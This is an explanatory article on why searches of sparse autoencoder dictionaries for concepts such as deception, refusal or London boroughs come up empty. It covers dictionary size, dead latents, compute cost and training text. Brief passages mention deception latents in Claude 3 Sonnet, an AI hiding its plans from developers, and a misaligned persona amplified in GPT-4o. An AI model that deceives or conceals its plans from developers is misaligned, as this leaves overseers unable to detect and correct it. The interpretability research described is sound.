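# Failed concept searches in sparse autoencoder dictionaries

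## What is a sparse dictionary, and what counts as a failed search?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can recognise, called latents. One latent may respond to French text, another to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and a single autoencoder can have millions of them. The autoencoder learns a direction for each latent, and these directions make up its dictionary. Some researchers have hoped that a large enough dictionary would list everything a model represents. More commonly, people search a dictionary for a latent that stands for a particular concept, such as deception, harmful intent or a London borough. The search fails when it returns no latent that the searcher accepts. This can happen because the model has no such concept, because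 of a problem with the dictionary, or because of the way somebody searched it.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation. The individual numbers rarely mean anything on their own, so much research on model internals relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the hypothesis with word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen", as though one direction represented gender and another royalty. A feature is a direction that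 the model itself uses to represent a concept. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature.

A neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions, a state called superposition. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, so representing more than m features requires some of their directions to overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks. They trained a network to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored extra features in overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference,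 meaning that a reading along one direction also picks up something from every feature whose direction overlaps with it.

An example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows why rarity helps. Three feature directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and the features take only positive strengths. If one feature is active with strength t, a reading along its own direction gives t and a reading along each of the others gives −t/2. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers all three strengths exactly. If all three features are active with equal strength, the directions cancel, the activation is zero, and no method can tell this case from the one where nothing is active. Superposition therefore works as long as few features are active together. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how far results on toy networks carry over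 to real ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a layer holds more features than dimensions, a list of its features has to be longer than the activation itself. A sparse autoencoder therefore rewrites each activation as a much longer vector in which almost every entry is zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form. For an activation x and a dictionary of n latents,

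z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset b, multiplies by a matrix with one row per latent, adds a bias, and applies an activation function σ that sets most entries to zero. The result z holds one activation value per latent. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's direction (a column of W_dec) by that latent's value, adds the products up, and restores the offset. The output x̂ is the reconstruction, and whatever separates it from x is the reconstruction error. In the basic version, training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

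L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the latents' values, so a larger λ reduces the number of active latents but makes the reconstruction worse.

Designs differ in how they enforce sparsity. In the ReLU design, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and an L1 penalty pushes small positive values towards zero during training. TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each latent a learned threshold. It sets values below the threshold to zero, leaves values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents. An autoencoder's L0 is the average number of latents active per token.

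A three-dimensional example shows the mechanism. The activation is x = (2.0, 0.2, 1.5), and the dictionary has five latents. For simplicity, every offset and bias is zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder.

| Latent | Direction | Before the activation function | After TopK with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
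| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1.36 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −1.32 | 0 |

The decoder returns 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.5 × (0, 0, 1) = (2.0, 0, 1.5). The reconstruction error is (0, 0.2, 0), and its squared length is 0.6% of the squared length of x. Latent 4 had a fairly high value before the activation function only because its direction overlaps with that of latent 1, and TopK set that value to zero.

Plain ReLU would have left latents 1 to 4 active and produced (2.82, 1.29, 1.5), a much worse match. An encoder bias of −1.4 would silence latents 2 and 4, but it would also cut latent 1 from 2.0 to 0.6 and latent 3 from 1.5 to 0.1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues describe this dilemma as the reason for a separate threshold: with ReLU, screening out false alarms means underestimating the true signals. A JumpReLU threshold of 1.4 gives the same answer here as TopK. (Training also adjusts the encoder's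 weights, so a real ReLU autoencoder does better than this one.)

Now suppose that the model uses the direction (0, 1, 0) for sarcasm, and that the 0.2 is there because the text is faintly sarcastic. The model has the concept, and the dictionary has a latent pointing in exactly that direction, but the latent is zero on this token, so the sarcasm component ends up in the reconstruction error.

Real dictionaries leave out much more than 0.6%. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they missed up to about a third of it. The share of dead latents, meaning those that never fired in a sample of 10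 million tokens, rose from roughly 2% in the smallest dictionary to 65% in the largest. Gao and colleagues reduced the dead share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. Even so, when they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions instead of the original activations, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Training uses no labels and no term in the loss refers to a concept, so a latent for deception appears only if it helps to rebuild activations from few active latents. Low loss does not guarantee recognisable latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with a single active latent per token could rebuild everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but would be of no interest.

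The word "feature" causes some confusion because many papers, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use it for the units of the autoencoder. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reserves "feature" for what the model operates on and uses "latent" for a direction the autoencoder has learned. The distinction matters for failed searches because a model can have a feature that has no corresponding latent in the dictionary.

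### Linear probes

The main alternative to searching a dictionary is to train a detector for the one concept. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) proposed the linear probe, a linear classifier that takes an activation x and learns from labelled examples while the model stays fixed. For a yes-or-no concept, it computes a weighted sum w·x + c and converts the result into a probability. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, probes for the correct class were wrong 94% of the time after the first residual block and 31% of the time after the last. The later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the earlier ones, but they hold it in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily.

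A probe is supervised, so it needs labelled examples and a concept named in advance, whereas an autoencoder learns its dictionary without either. But the probe can combine any number of directions and use the whole activation, including everything an autoencoder would leave in its reconstruction error. In the worked example, a probe with the weights (0, 1, 0) recovers the 0.2 of sarcasm that the two active latents leave out.

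That freedom makes a successful probe harder to interpret, since it may have learned something that only correlates with the concept. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for the truth of statements that did poorly on negated sentences, even when they had been trained on the positive versions of those sentences and on other negated sentences. The probes had probably learned a property that correlated with truth in the training sets.

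A low score from a linear probe is also only weak evidence that the information is absent. Shi and colleagues consider two rare features that share one dimension with opposite signs, so the activation is the first feature's strength minus the second's. The best linear probe explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare they are. A nonlinear probe that separates positive from negative values explains nearly all of it, because the two features seldom occur together. *Representation in large language models* treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong but defeasible evidence of absence, which is compatible with this result if the attempts include nonlinear probes.

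### Three explanations of an empty search

*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) presents a map of 16,384 latents from Gemma Scope, Google's published set of autoencoders for its Gemma models. A language model has written a short description of each latent, and readers can search these descriptions for a concept by typing in a word. Gao and colleagues instead searched using labelled data for 61 known concepts. For each concept, they fitted a small classifier to every latent in turn and kept the latent that predicted the concept best. This method always returns a best latent, so a search fails only if that latent's predictions fall short of a chosen standard.

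An empty result then has three possible explanations:

1. The model lacks the concept.
2. The model has the concept, but the dictionary lacks a latent for it.
3. The dictionary has a latent for the concept, but the search missed it.

A search can fail because the model doesn't represent the concept, because the dictionary has no latent for it, or because the search missed the latent. Only the first reason is a fact about the model. If the dictionary lacks the latent, searching it more carefully won't help, but a dictionary of another size, or one trained on another layer or other text, might have it. If the search missed the latent, a better search of the same dictionary can find it. Some cases are hard to classify. When several narrow latents each cover part of a concept, whether the search failed depends on whether the searcher requires a single latent or accepts a group.

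A search's miss rate is the probability that it finds nothing when the model does have the concept. Gaps in the dictionary and oversights in the search both raise this rate, and without a rough idea of its size, we can't tell how strongly an empty result suggests that the concept is absent. There is reason to expect a higher miss rate for a named concept than the general success of autoencoders would suggest. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that these tools are especially powerful for discovering unknown concepts and may be less effective for acting on known ones. Any interesting latent is useful to someone exploring a dictionary, but a search for deception has to find a particular one.

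### Three senses of having a concept

The first explanation, that the model lacks the concept, is itself ambiguous. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, reviewed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation and sorted the uses into three levels: an internal state may carry information, may carry it in a usable form, or may actually be used. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer scale of six levels, from "some decoder does better than chance" up to a full account of the computation. For dictionary searches, three senses of "the model has the concept" are enough:

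- **The information can be read off.** Some procedure trained on the activations can tell whether the concept is present.
- **The model stores the concept as a feature.** There is a direction in activation space along which the activation moves when the concept is present.
- **The model's behaviour depends on the concept.** Removing or strengthening the concept inside the model changes its output in the way one would expect.

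Reading information off is the weakest of these, and it can succeed even when the model is untrained. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, and the random layers alone brought the probes' error down from 8% to 2%, although those layers had learned nothing about digits. A probe can also succeed by combining features that stand for other things. If a model has one direction for French and another for contracts, but no separate feature for French contracts, a probe could still detect French contracts by adding the two readings and setting a high threshold. A sparse autoencoder that returned only a French latent and a contract latent would describe this model correctly, and a search for a "French contract" latent would correctly find nothing.

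Showing that a model's behaviour depends on a piece of information takes a different kind of evidence, because an activation can hold readable information that the rest of the model doesn't use. Researchers have to change the activation and watch the output. The effect can vary in size. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers found single neurons that detect French text and then switched one off. The prediction loss rose by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

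Behaviour can also depend on a concept that has no single direction. Shi and colleagues cite work in which models appeared to arrange the days of the week in a circle within a plane, and changing the activation within that plane changed the models' answers. They add that the circle may instead come from ordinary features that are correlated.

A dictionary contains only directions, so searching it bears most directly on whether the model stores the concept as a feature. People who search for deception usually care about behaviour, and inferring behaviour from a feature is uncertain even when the search succeeds. Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying and deception in Claude 3 Sonnet and showed that manipulating them changed the model's output. They still warned against reading much into the existence of these latents, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually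 lying are different.

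## How large must a dictionary be before a rare concept gets its own latent?

A sparse autoencoder has a fixed number of latents, and a latent for a concept reduces reconstruction error only on tokens where that concept appears. Training therefore favours common concepts. If the dictionary is too small, a rare concept gets no latent of its own even when the model has a feature for it. Templeton and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how the dictionary size needed depends on a concept's rarity. They checked their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet against lists of known concepts.

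### The feature-completeness study

To look for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short prompt naming it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents with the highest values on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described what each latent responds to, and a human rater accepted a latent if its description identified the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. A latent described as responding to mid-20th-century physicists "such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but one described with "especially Richard Feynman" instead would just pass.

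Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs, so roughly 13 were missing. Larger dictionaries covered more concepts. For example, the two larger ones contain a group of latents about earthquakes, but the researchers found nothing related among the nearest latents in the smallest.

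The model can list the boroughs, but the search found no latent for 40% of them. This gap could have several causes. The dictionaries describe only the model's middle layer, so they could miss boroughs represented in other layers. A borough's latent might also have ranked below the top five on the last token, which were the only ones the rater considered. Or the model might be able to list the boroughs without having a separate direction for each one. Templeton and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the model contains many more features than they had found. That is a natural reading, but the experiment doesn't rule out the other explanations.

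### The frequency rule

The researchers then studied what determines whether a concept gets a latent. They took 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They preferred concepts with a single unambiguous name and chose names that ranged from very common to very rare. To estimate a concept's frequency, they counted how often its name appeared between two spaces in text resembling the dictionaries' training data. This count has some errors. For example, it counts the verb "lead" as a mention of the metal.

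Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, and elements that it mentioned rarely or never did not. The frequency at which a latent became likely was similar in all four categories, and it fell as the dictionaries grew. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents:

f₅₀ ≲ 1 / N_alive

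The distinction between alive and dead latents makes a large difference here, as the figures for the three dictionaries show.

| Total latents | Share dead | Alive latents | One divided by the alive latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 1 mention per 1.03 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 mention per 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 mention per 11.7 million tokens |

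For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million alive latents, the rule gives a frequency of 1/12,000,000, or about 83 mentions in every billion tokens. A concept at that frequency had a slightly better than even chance of having a latent. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents, some 85 times as many. If 65% of the latents were dead, as in the largest dictionary, the new one would need nearly 3 billion latents in total.

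A concept at the threshold frequency has an even chance of having its own latent. That chance rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of frequency, so some concepts below the threshold have a latent and some above it don't. When the researchers multiplied each frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

Templeton and colleagues suggest a possible link to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item has a frequency of about c/n, where c is a constant. If a dictionary gave concepts their own latents in order of frequency, starting with the most common, the rarest concept covered by N alive latents would have a frequency of about c/N. This explains why the threshold should fall in proportion to 1/N, but not why the constant should be close to one.

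The rule comes from three dictionaries trained on one layer of one model, using text very similar to the model's own training text. The study therefore can't show whether a rare element lacks a latent because it was rare in the autoencoder's training text, or because it was rare in the model's and the model represents it only weakly.

The rule is also hard to apply to a concept like deception, because a story can describe a deception without using any particular word. The researchers tested names that a text search can count. Deception in general is common in text, so rarity is unlikely to explain a failure to find it. A narrower concept, such as an AI system hiding its plans from its developers, could be far rarer, but counting words would be a poor way to estimate how rare.

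Later work on images also supports the link between frequency and coverage. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled concepts in images, including photographs of birds. The autoencoder learned no dedicated latent for purple underparts, which the paper attributes to how few of the birds had them. The experiments also showed that larger dictionaries can score higher by chance, because more latents provide more opportunities for a coincidental match. Matching scores rose steadily between 128 and 4,096 latents even for an untrained autoencoder, so the researchers subtracted the untrained score. The Claude 3 Sonnet study is less exposed to this problem because its rater saw five descriptions per concept regardless of dictionary size.

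Dictionary size also affects whether a result is repeatable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) found that dictionary size relative to the frequency distribution helps determine which features an autoencoder learns consistently, and that larger dictionaries learn more features consistently. So near the threshold, one training run may well produce a latent for a concept when another doesn't.

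A theoretical analysis from 2025 suggests that the number of concepts covered may grow more slowly than the dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that fill a curve or surface (a manifold), like the possible circle for the days of the week, instead of a single direction. An autoencoder can keep reducing its error on such a feature by covering it with more and more latents, and those latents are then unavailable for rare features. The analysis assumes that the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the error left after giving a feature n latents is proportional to n^−β. Minimising the total expected error then gives each feature a number of latents proportional to

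i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is smaller than α, most latents go to common features, and the number of features with at least one latent grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the size of the dictionary. With illustrative values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times as large would cover about 5.4 times as many features.

This is compatible with the frequency rule. With the same numbers, the lowest frequency covered falls by a factor of about 12.6, close to the tenfold fall that the rule predicts. However, there are fewer new features in the newly covered range than the number of extra latents might suggest.

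### Concepts that share latents

A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction, because several broader latents can express it together. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a dictionary that could specify New York City with two latents, one for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. The rater in their study would not have accepted either as a latent for New York City, since neither description singles it out.

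Such a combination can be a good solution for the autoencoder. A dedicated latent would replace two active latents with one, which would lower the sparsity penalty, but only on tokens where the concept appears. If the concept is rare, using that latent for something else may reduce the loss more. The combination may also be inexact, and anything particular to New York City that the two broader latents don't capture would end up in the reconstruction error.

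Finding no dedicated latent is therefore weaker evidence than finding no trace of the concept in the dictionary's output. A classifier that uses several latents at once could pick out New York City where a search through one latent at a time would fail. The missing latent also doesn't show how the model stores the concept. The model may combine two more general features, as with the French contracts in the previous section, in which case the dictionary describes the model correctly.

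### Dead latents

In some dictionaries, a large share of the latents never fire, and ordinary training can't easily repair them. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. The gradient for a latent's decoder direction is proportional to the latent's value, which is zero when the latent is silent. The gradient for its encoder weights is proportional to the slope of the activation function, which is also zero when the latent is silent. A latent that is silent on every token therefore receives no gradient, so its weights don't change.

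*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes two ways a latent can be dead. Its value before the activation function may be negative on every input, so ReLU always sets it to zero. In a TopK autoencoder, the value may instead be positive but never among the k largest. In the previous section's worked example, latent 5 was inactive because its value was negative, and latent 4 was inactive because two other values were larger. Either latent would be dead if the same thing happened on every token.

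Researchers have several ways to revive dead latents. One is resampling, in which they periodically give the dead latents new weights that point towards activations the dictionary reconstructs badly. Gao and colleagues instead added an auxiliary loss, called AuxK. During training, they flagged a latent as dead if it had not fired for some fixed number of tokens, typically 10 million. They then used the dead latents with the highest values before the activation function, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the main dictionary:

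e = x − x̂

L_total = L + α‖e − ê‖²

Here ê is the dead latents' reconstruction of the error e, and α is a small weight, typically 1/32. The extra term falls when the dead latents reconstruct part of the error left by the alive ones, so it gives the dead latents a gradient they otherwise lack. It increases computation by only about 10%.

Along with using this loss, the researchers initialized each latent's encoder weights to point in the same direction as its decoder weights. Up to 90% of the latents in their tests died with neither measure, compared with 7% in their GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million latents, which used both.

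The share of dead latents varies widely across other dictionaries. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports about 75% dead latents in each of its dictionaries for Othello-GPT, a small model trained on the board game Othello. Those dictionaries had only 1,024 latents each and reconstructed the activations almost perfectly. Low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that most of a dictionary is in use.

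Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders of the same design on many kinds of model and found death rates from under 5% to over 95%. They traced much of the difference to the average activation. A latent's value before the activation function is the sum of a constant part, which comes from the average activation, and a part that varies with the input. If the average is large compared with the variation, the constant part decides whether the latent fires, and latents pointing away from the average never do. The researchers measured this with the ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where μ is the average activation and σ the standard deviation across tokens. At the start of training, the probability that a latent is negative on every one of 100,000 samples is approximately

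P(dead) = Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For γ = 1 this is about 1 in 100,000. For γ = 15, roughly the value in the protein model AlphaFold3, it is 39%, and competition for the top k places kills many more. Subtracting the average activation before training reduced the share dead at the start from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3.

Dead latents are easier to avoid in language models, and Simon and colleagues could train dictionaries without any for every language model they tried. But a dictionary's total size can be misleading. In their results for ESM3, another protein model, a dictionary trained after subtracting the average recovered more biological concepts than one trained without this step that had four times as many latents.

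The number of alive latents is thus a better guide to coverage than the total. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many alive ones, and the frequency threshold tracked the alive count. Even the alive count overstates the variety of concepts, because some of the new latents are narrower versions of old ones (feature splitting). For example, one San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to eleven in the largest. Some alive latents also have no clear meaning. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), which accompanied the work of Gao and colleagues, reports that many of its latents fire with no clear pattern.

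A latent that responds perfectly to a concept found once in a billion tokens has only about a 1% chance of firing in a sample of 10 million, so the test for death would almost always count it as dead. *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, uses a much smaller sample of 100,000 tokens. It considers around 10% inactive latents satisfactory and notes that this group includes both extremely rare latents and possible training failures.

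The auxiliary loss may disrupt latents for rare concepts. If a working latent doesn't fire for 10 million tokens, training treats it as dead and starts adjusting it to reconstruct other errors. Gao and colleagues describe one firing per 10 million tokens as in some sense the minimum rate for their dictionaries, but add that the small weight on the auxiliary loss may allow lower rates.

### The cost of covering rarer concepts

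Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, but they thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding them all. They expected finding every feature in every layer to take much more computing power than training the model, and they called this untenable without far more efficient methods. OpenAI wrote that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model might need billions or trillions of latents.

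Training compute grows faster than dictionary size because a larger dictionary also needs more training data. Compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. If a concept must appear a fixed number of times in the training data before an autoencoder learns it, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents, and compute grows with the square of that number. Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much compute.

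Gao and colleagues measured a slower increase. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for a dictionary's training to converge grew roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65. On that trend, the same enlargement would take about 1,500 times as much compute. They point out that the trend can't continue forever, because the number of tokens from which each latent learns would approach zero. Their largest dictionary trained on 40 billion tokens, in which a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about 40 times. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

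Covering many layers takes a lot of compute and storage, even with smaller dictionaries. For the first Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much compute as it took to train Gemma 2 9B, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. For the second version, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion autoencoder parameters in total.

These newer releases cover more layers, but each dictionary is much smaller than the largest ones from 2024. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 latents for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, but dictionaries with a million latents for only four layers of each model. On the download page *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the developers recommend 64,000 or 256,000 latents for most purposes. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen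 models with dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 latents. Its dictionaries for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model have 80,000.

If the frequency rule held for these models and every latent were alive, a concept would need about one mention per 80,000 tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent in that Qwen3.5 dictionary. For the largest Gemma dictionaries, it would need about one per million. The threshold was about one per 12 million for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary that lacked latents for some 40% of the London boroughs. We could therefore learn very little about the model from a failed search for a borough in one of the newer dictionaries.

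Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, argued in the company's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2024), that the shortfall could be permanent. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, which he put at 13 million latents, had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah assumed that each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in the training data. Claude could also identify Olah himself, but the team was a long way from finding a latent for him. Some features might exist only to recall particular memorised passages, and these could be numerous and extremely rare.

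He compared such features to dark matter. They might make up the vast majority of a network's features, even though each matters little because it is rarely active. It might also be effectively impossible to resolve features rarer than some limit. The argument assumes that the model stores small facts as separate features. If the model instead computes its answer about an intersection from features for the two streets, the number of missing features could be much smaller.

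Olah left open whether new methods could be orders of magnitude more efficient. Someone looking for one known concept can use less compute by training the dictionary on text where that concept is common.

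## Does it matter what text the dictionary was trained on?

The Claude 3 Sonnet study left open how much a missing latent is due to the autoencoder's training text and how much to the model. One way to find out is to train autoencoders on different text while keeping the model fixed. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this for refusal, a chatbot's tendency to decline harmful requests.

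### The refusal study

The researchers trained two dictionaries on activations from the middle of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot with 24 layers. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. One used the Pile, a large collection of general text that they describe as web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of logged conversations with chatbots. They put the Pile documents into the model's chat format, as though a user had sent them, so both dictionaries were trained on text in that format.

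On general measures, each dictionary did somewhat better on its own kind of text.

| Training text | Variance explained on chats | L0 on chats | Variance explained on web text | L0 on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 81.2% | 57 | 74.2% | 71 |
| Web text | 75.4% | 75 | 80.8% | 63 |

A gap of six percentage points on chats doesn't look like much. The researchers then tested the dictionaries on a direction that earlier work by Arditi and colleagues had tied to refusal in chat models. To compute it, they took 64 contrast pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless instruction, and recorded the activation x at the last token of each prompt. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

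r = mean(x on harmful prompts) − mean(x on harmless prompts)

Whatever the two sets of prompts have in common largely cancels out. To see how much of r a dictionary captures, they replaced every activation with its reconstruction x̂ and took the same difference:

r̂ = mean(x̂ on harmful prompts) − mean(x̂ on harmless prompts) = Σ mᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and mᵢ is the latent's average value on the harmful prompts minus its average on the harmless ones. The decoder's offset appears in both averages, so it cancels. The chat dictionary's r̂ was much closer in direction to r than the web-text dictionary's, and its relative error was smaller, even though the chat dictionary used fewer latents per token.

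The researchers next tested how many latents each dictionary needed to approximate r. They ranked the latents by the size of mᵢ, kept the top k, and fitted new coefficients to bring their weighted sum as close to r as possible. The web-text dictionary needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the chat dictionary.

They also looked at the three highest-ranked latents in each dictionary, using the chat texts on which each latent fired most strongly.

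| Dictionary | mᵢ | What the latent responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 1.55 | Format markers at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| Chat logs | 0.92 | The same, often with sexual content |
| Chat logs | −0.79 | Format markers at the end of a harmless instruction |
| Web text | 1.18 | Format markers, but often at the end of the chatbot's response |
| Web text | 0.99 | Line breaks, often in text about chemistry |
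| Web text | −0.84 | Format markers at the end of a harmless instruction |

The web-text latent closest in direction to r was a different one, which seemed to respond to harm in general and often fired on words like "bomb" and "terrorists". Someone with only this dictionary could have searched it for refusal, found a broad harm latent and some formatting latents, and wrongly reported that the model has no refusal feature. Training the dictionary on different text would have prevented this error.

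Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful instructions are much rarer in the Pile than harmful text in general, so a latent for them would be a poor use of a small dictionary. If the frequency rule held for this model, a concept would need to appear about once in 33,000 tokens, or some 12,000 times in the training set, to have an even chance of getting a latent. Web pages often mention bombs but rarely contain requests for a chatbot to help build one, while chat logs could plausibly contain enough harmful requests to reach that threshold.

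The researchers also used the same two sets of text to train two dictionaries on activations from the base model, the version of Qwen before its training as a chatbot. They again tested the dictionaries against the refusal direction from the chat model. The dictionary trained on the base model with chat logs reconstructed this direction better than the one trained on the chat model with web text, and it had a latent closer to the direction than any in the other dictionary. For this task, the text mattered more than the version of the model.

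These results all come from one very small model, with one dictionary for each combination of model and text, so we can't tell how much they would vary between training runs. The dictionaries used the older ReLU design, and the researchers didn't know whether the results would carry over to TopK or JumpReLU. They also left open whether a much larger web-text dictionary would have solved the problem.

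### Dictionaries for chat models

Later work found a similar shortfall in a larger model with a newer design. For *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries of 65,536 latents on general text for base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. For Gemma 2 2B, they computed a refusal direction from the chat version and tried to rebuild it from the latents that responded most to harmful instructions. The best single latent had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with the refusal direction, where 1 means the same direction. With 64 latents, the similarity reached 0.51, so they accounted for only about a quarter of the direction's squared length.

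General reconstruction again worsened far less. Moving from general text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base to the chat model added another 2–3%. Dictionaries for the Qwen2.5 models lost very little. The researchers attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

They explain these results by "feature drift", meaning that training a model as a chatbot mostly changes when its existing features are active and adds few new ones. To test this, they examined tokens whose base and chat activations differed substantially. The dictionaries still reconstructed the chat activations fairly well, but only 10–50% of the latents active in either version were active in both. In Gemma 2 2B, only five of the 64 latents that responded most to harmful instructions in the base version were also among the top 64 in the chat version.

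If refusal in a chat model is a new combination of old features, a search for a single refusal latent could fail even in a good dictionary. The Qwen study points to a simpler explanation in at least one model, which is that the dictionary needed to be trained on chats. Doing so produced a single latent close to the refusal direction. Both explanations could be true. The base-model dictionary trained on chats also had such a latent, which suggests that a similar direction existed before the model learned to refuse.

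General text can be enough when the dictionary is very large. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of text like its pretraining data. They applied it to chat versions of the model and, as Galichin and colleagues recount, identified latents for a "misaligned persona" that further training on harmful content had amplified. That dictionary had 64 times as many latents as those in the refusal study and was trained on 340 times as much text, so its success doesn't show that a small dictionary trained on web text would be enough.

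Training on chat data raises a practical problem, because autoencoder training usually joins unrelated texts and cuts them into blocks of fixed length. An activation can then depend on an earlier text unrelated to the current conversation. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) processed each conversation separately, and the reconstruction error fell from 5.20 to 0.65 on their logarithmic scale. Some published collections now include dictionaries for chat models. For example, *gemma scope 2 4b it* belongs to a set with separate dictionaries for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3.

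### Enriching the text with a chosen concept

Someone who knows in advance which concept they want to find can add text about it to the dictionary's training data. Anthropic tried this in 2024 after finding that even its dictionary of 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet had few that were specific to biological weapons. The most relevant ones concerned materials for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. The team mixed synthetic text about biological weapons into the training data, and the new dictionary had latents for modifying pathogens and for dispersing viral particles. The team described this result as preliminary.

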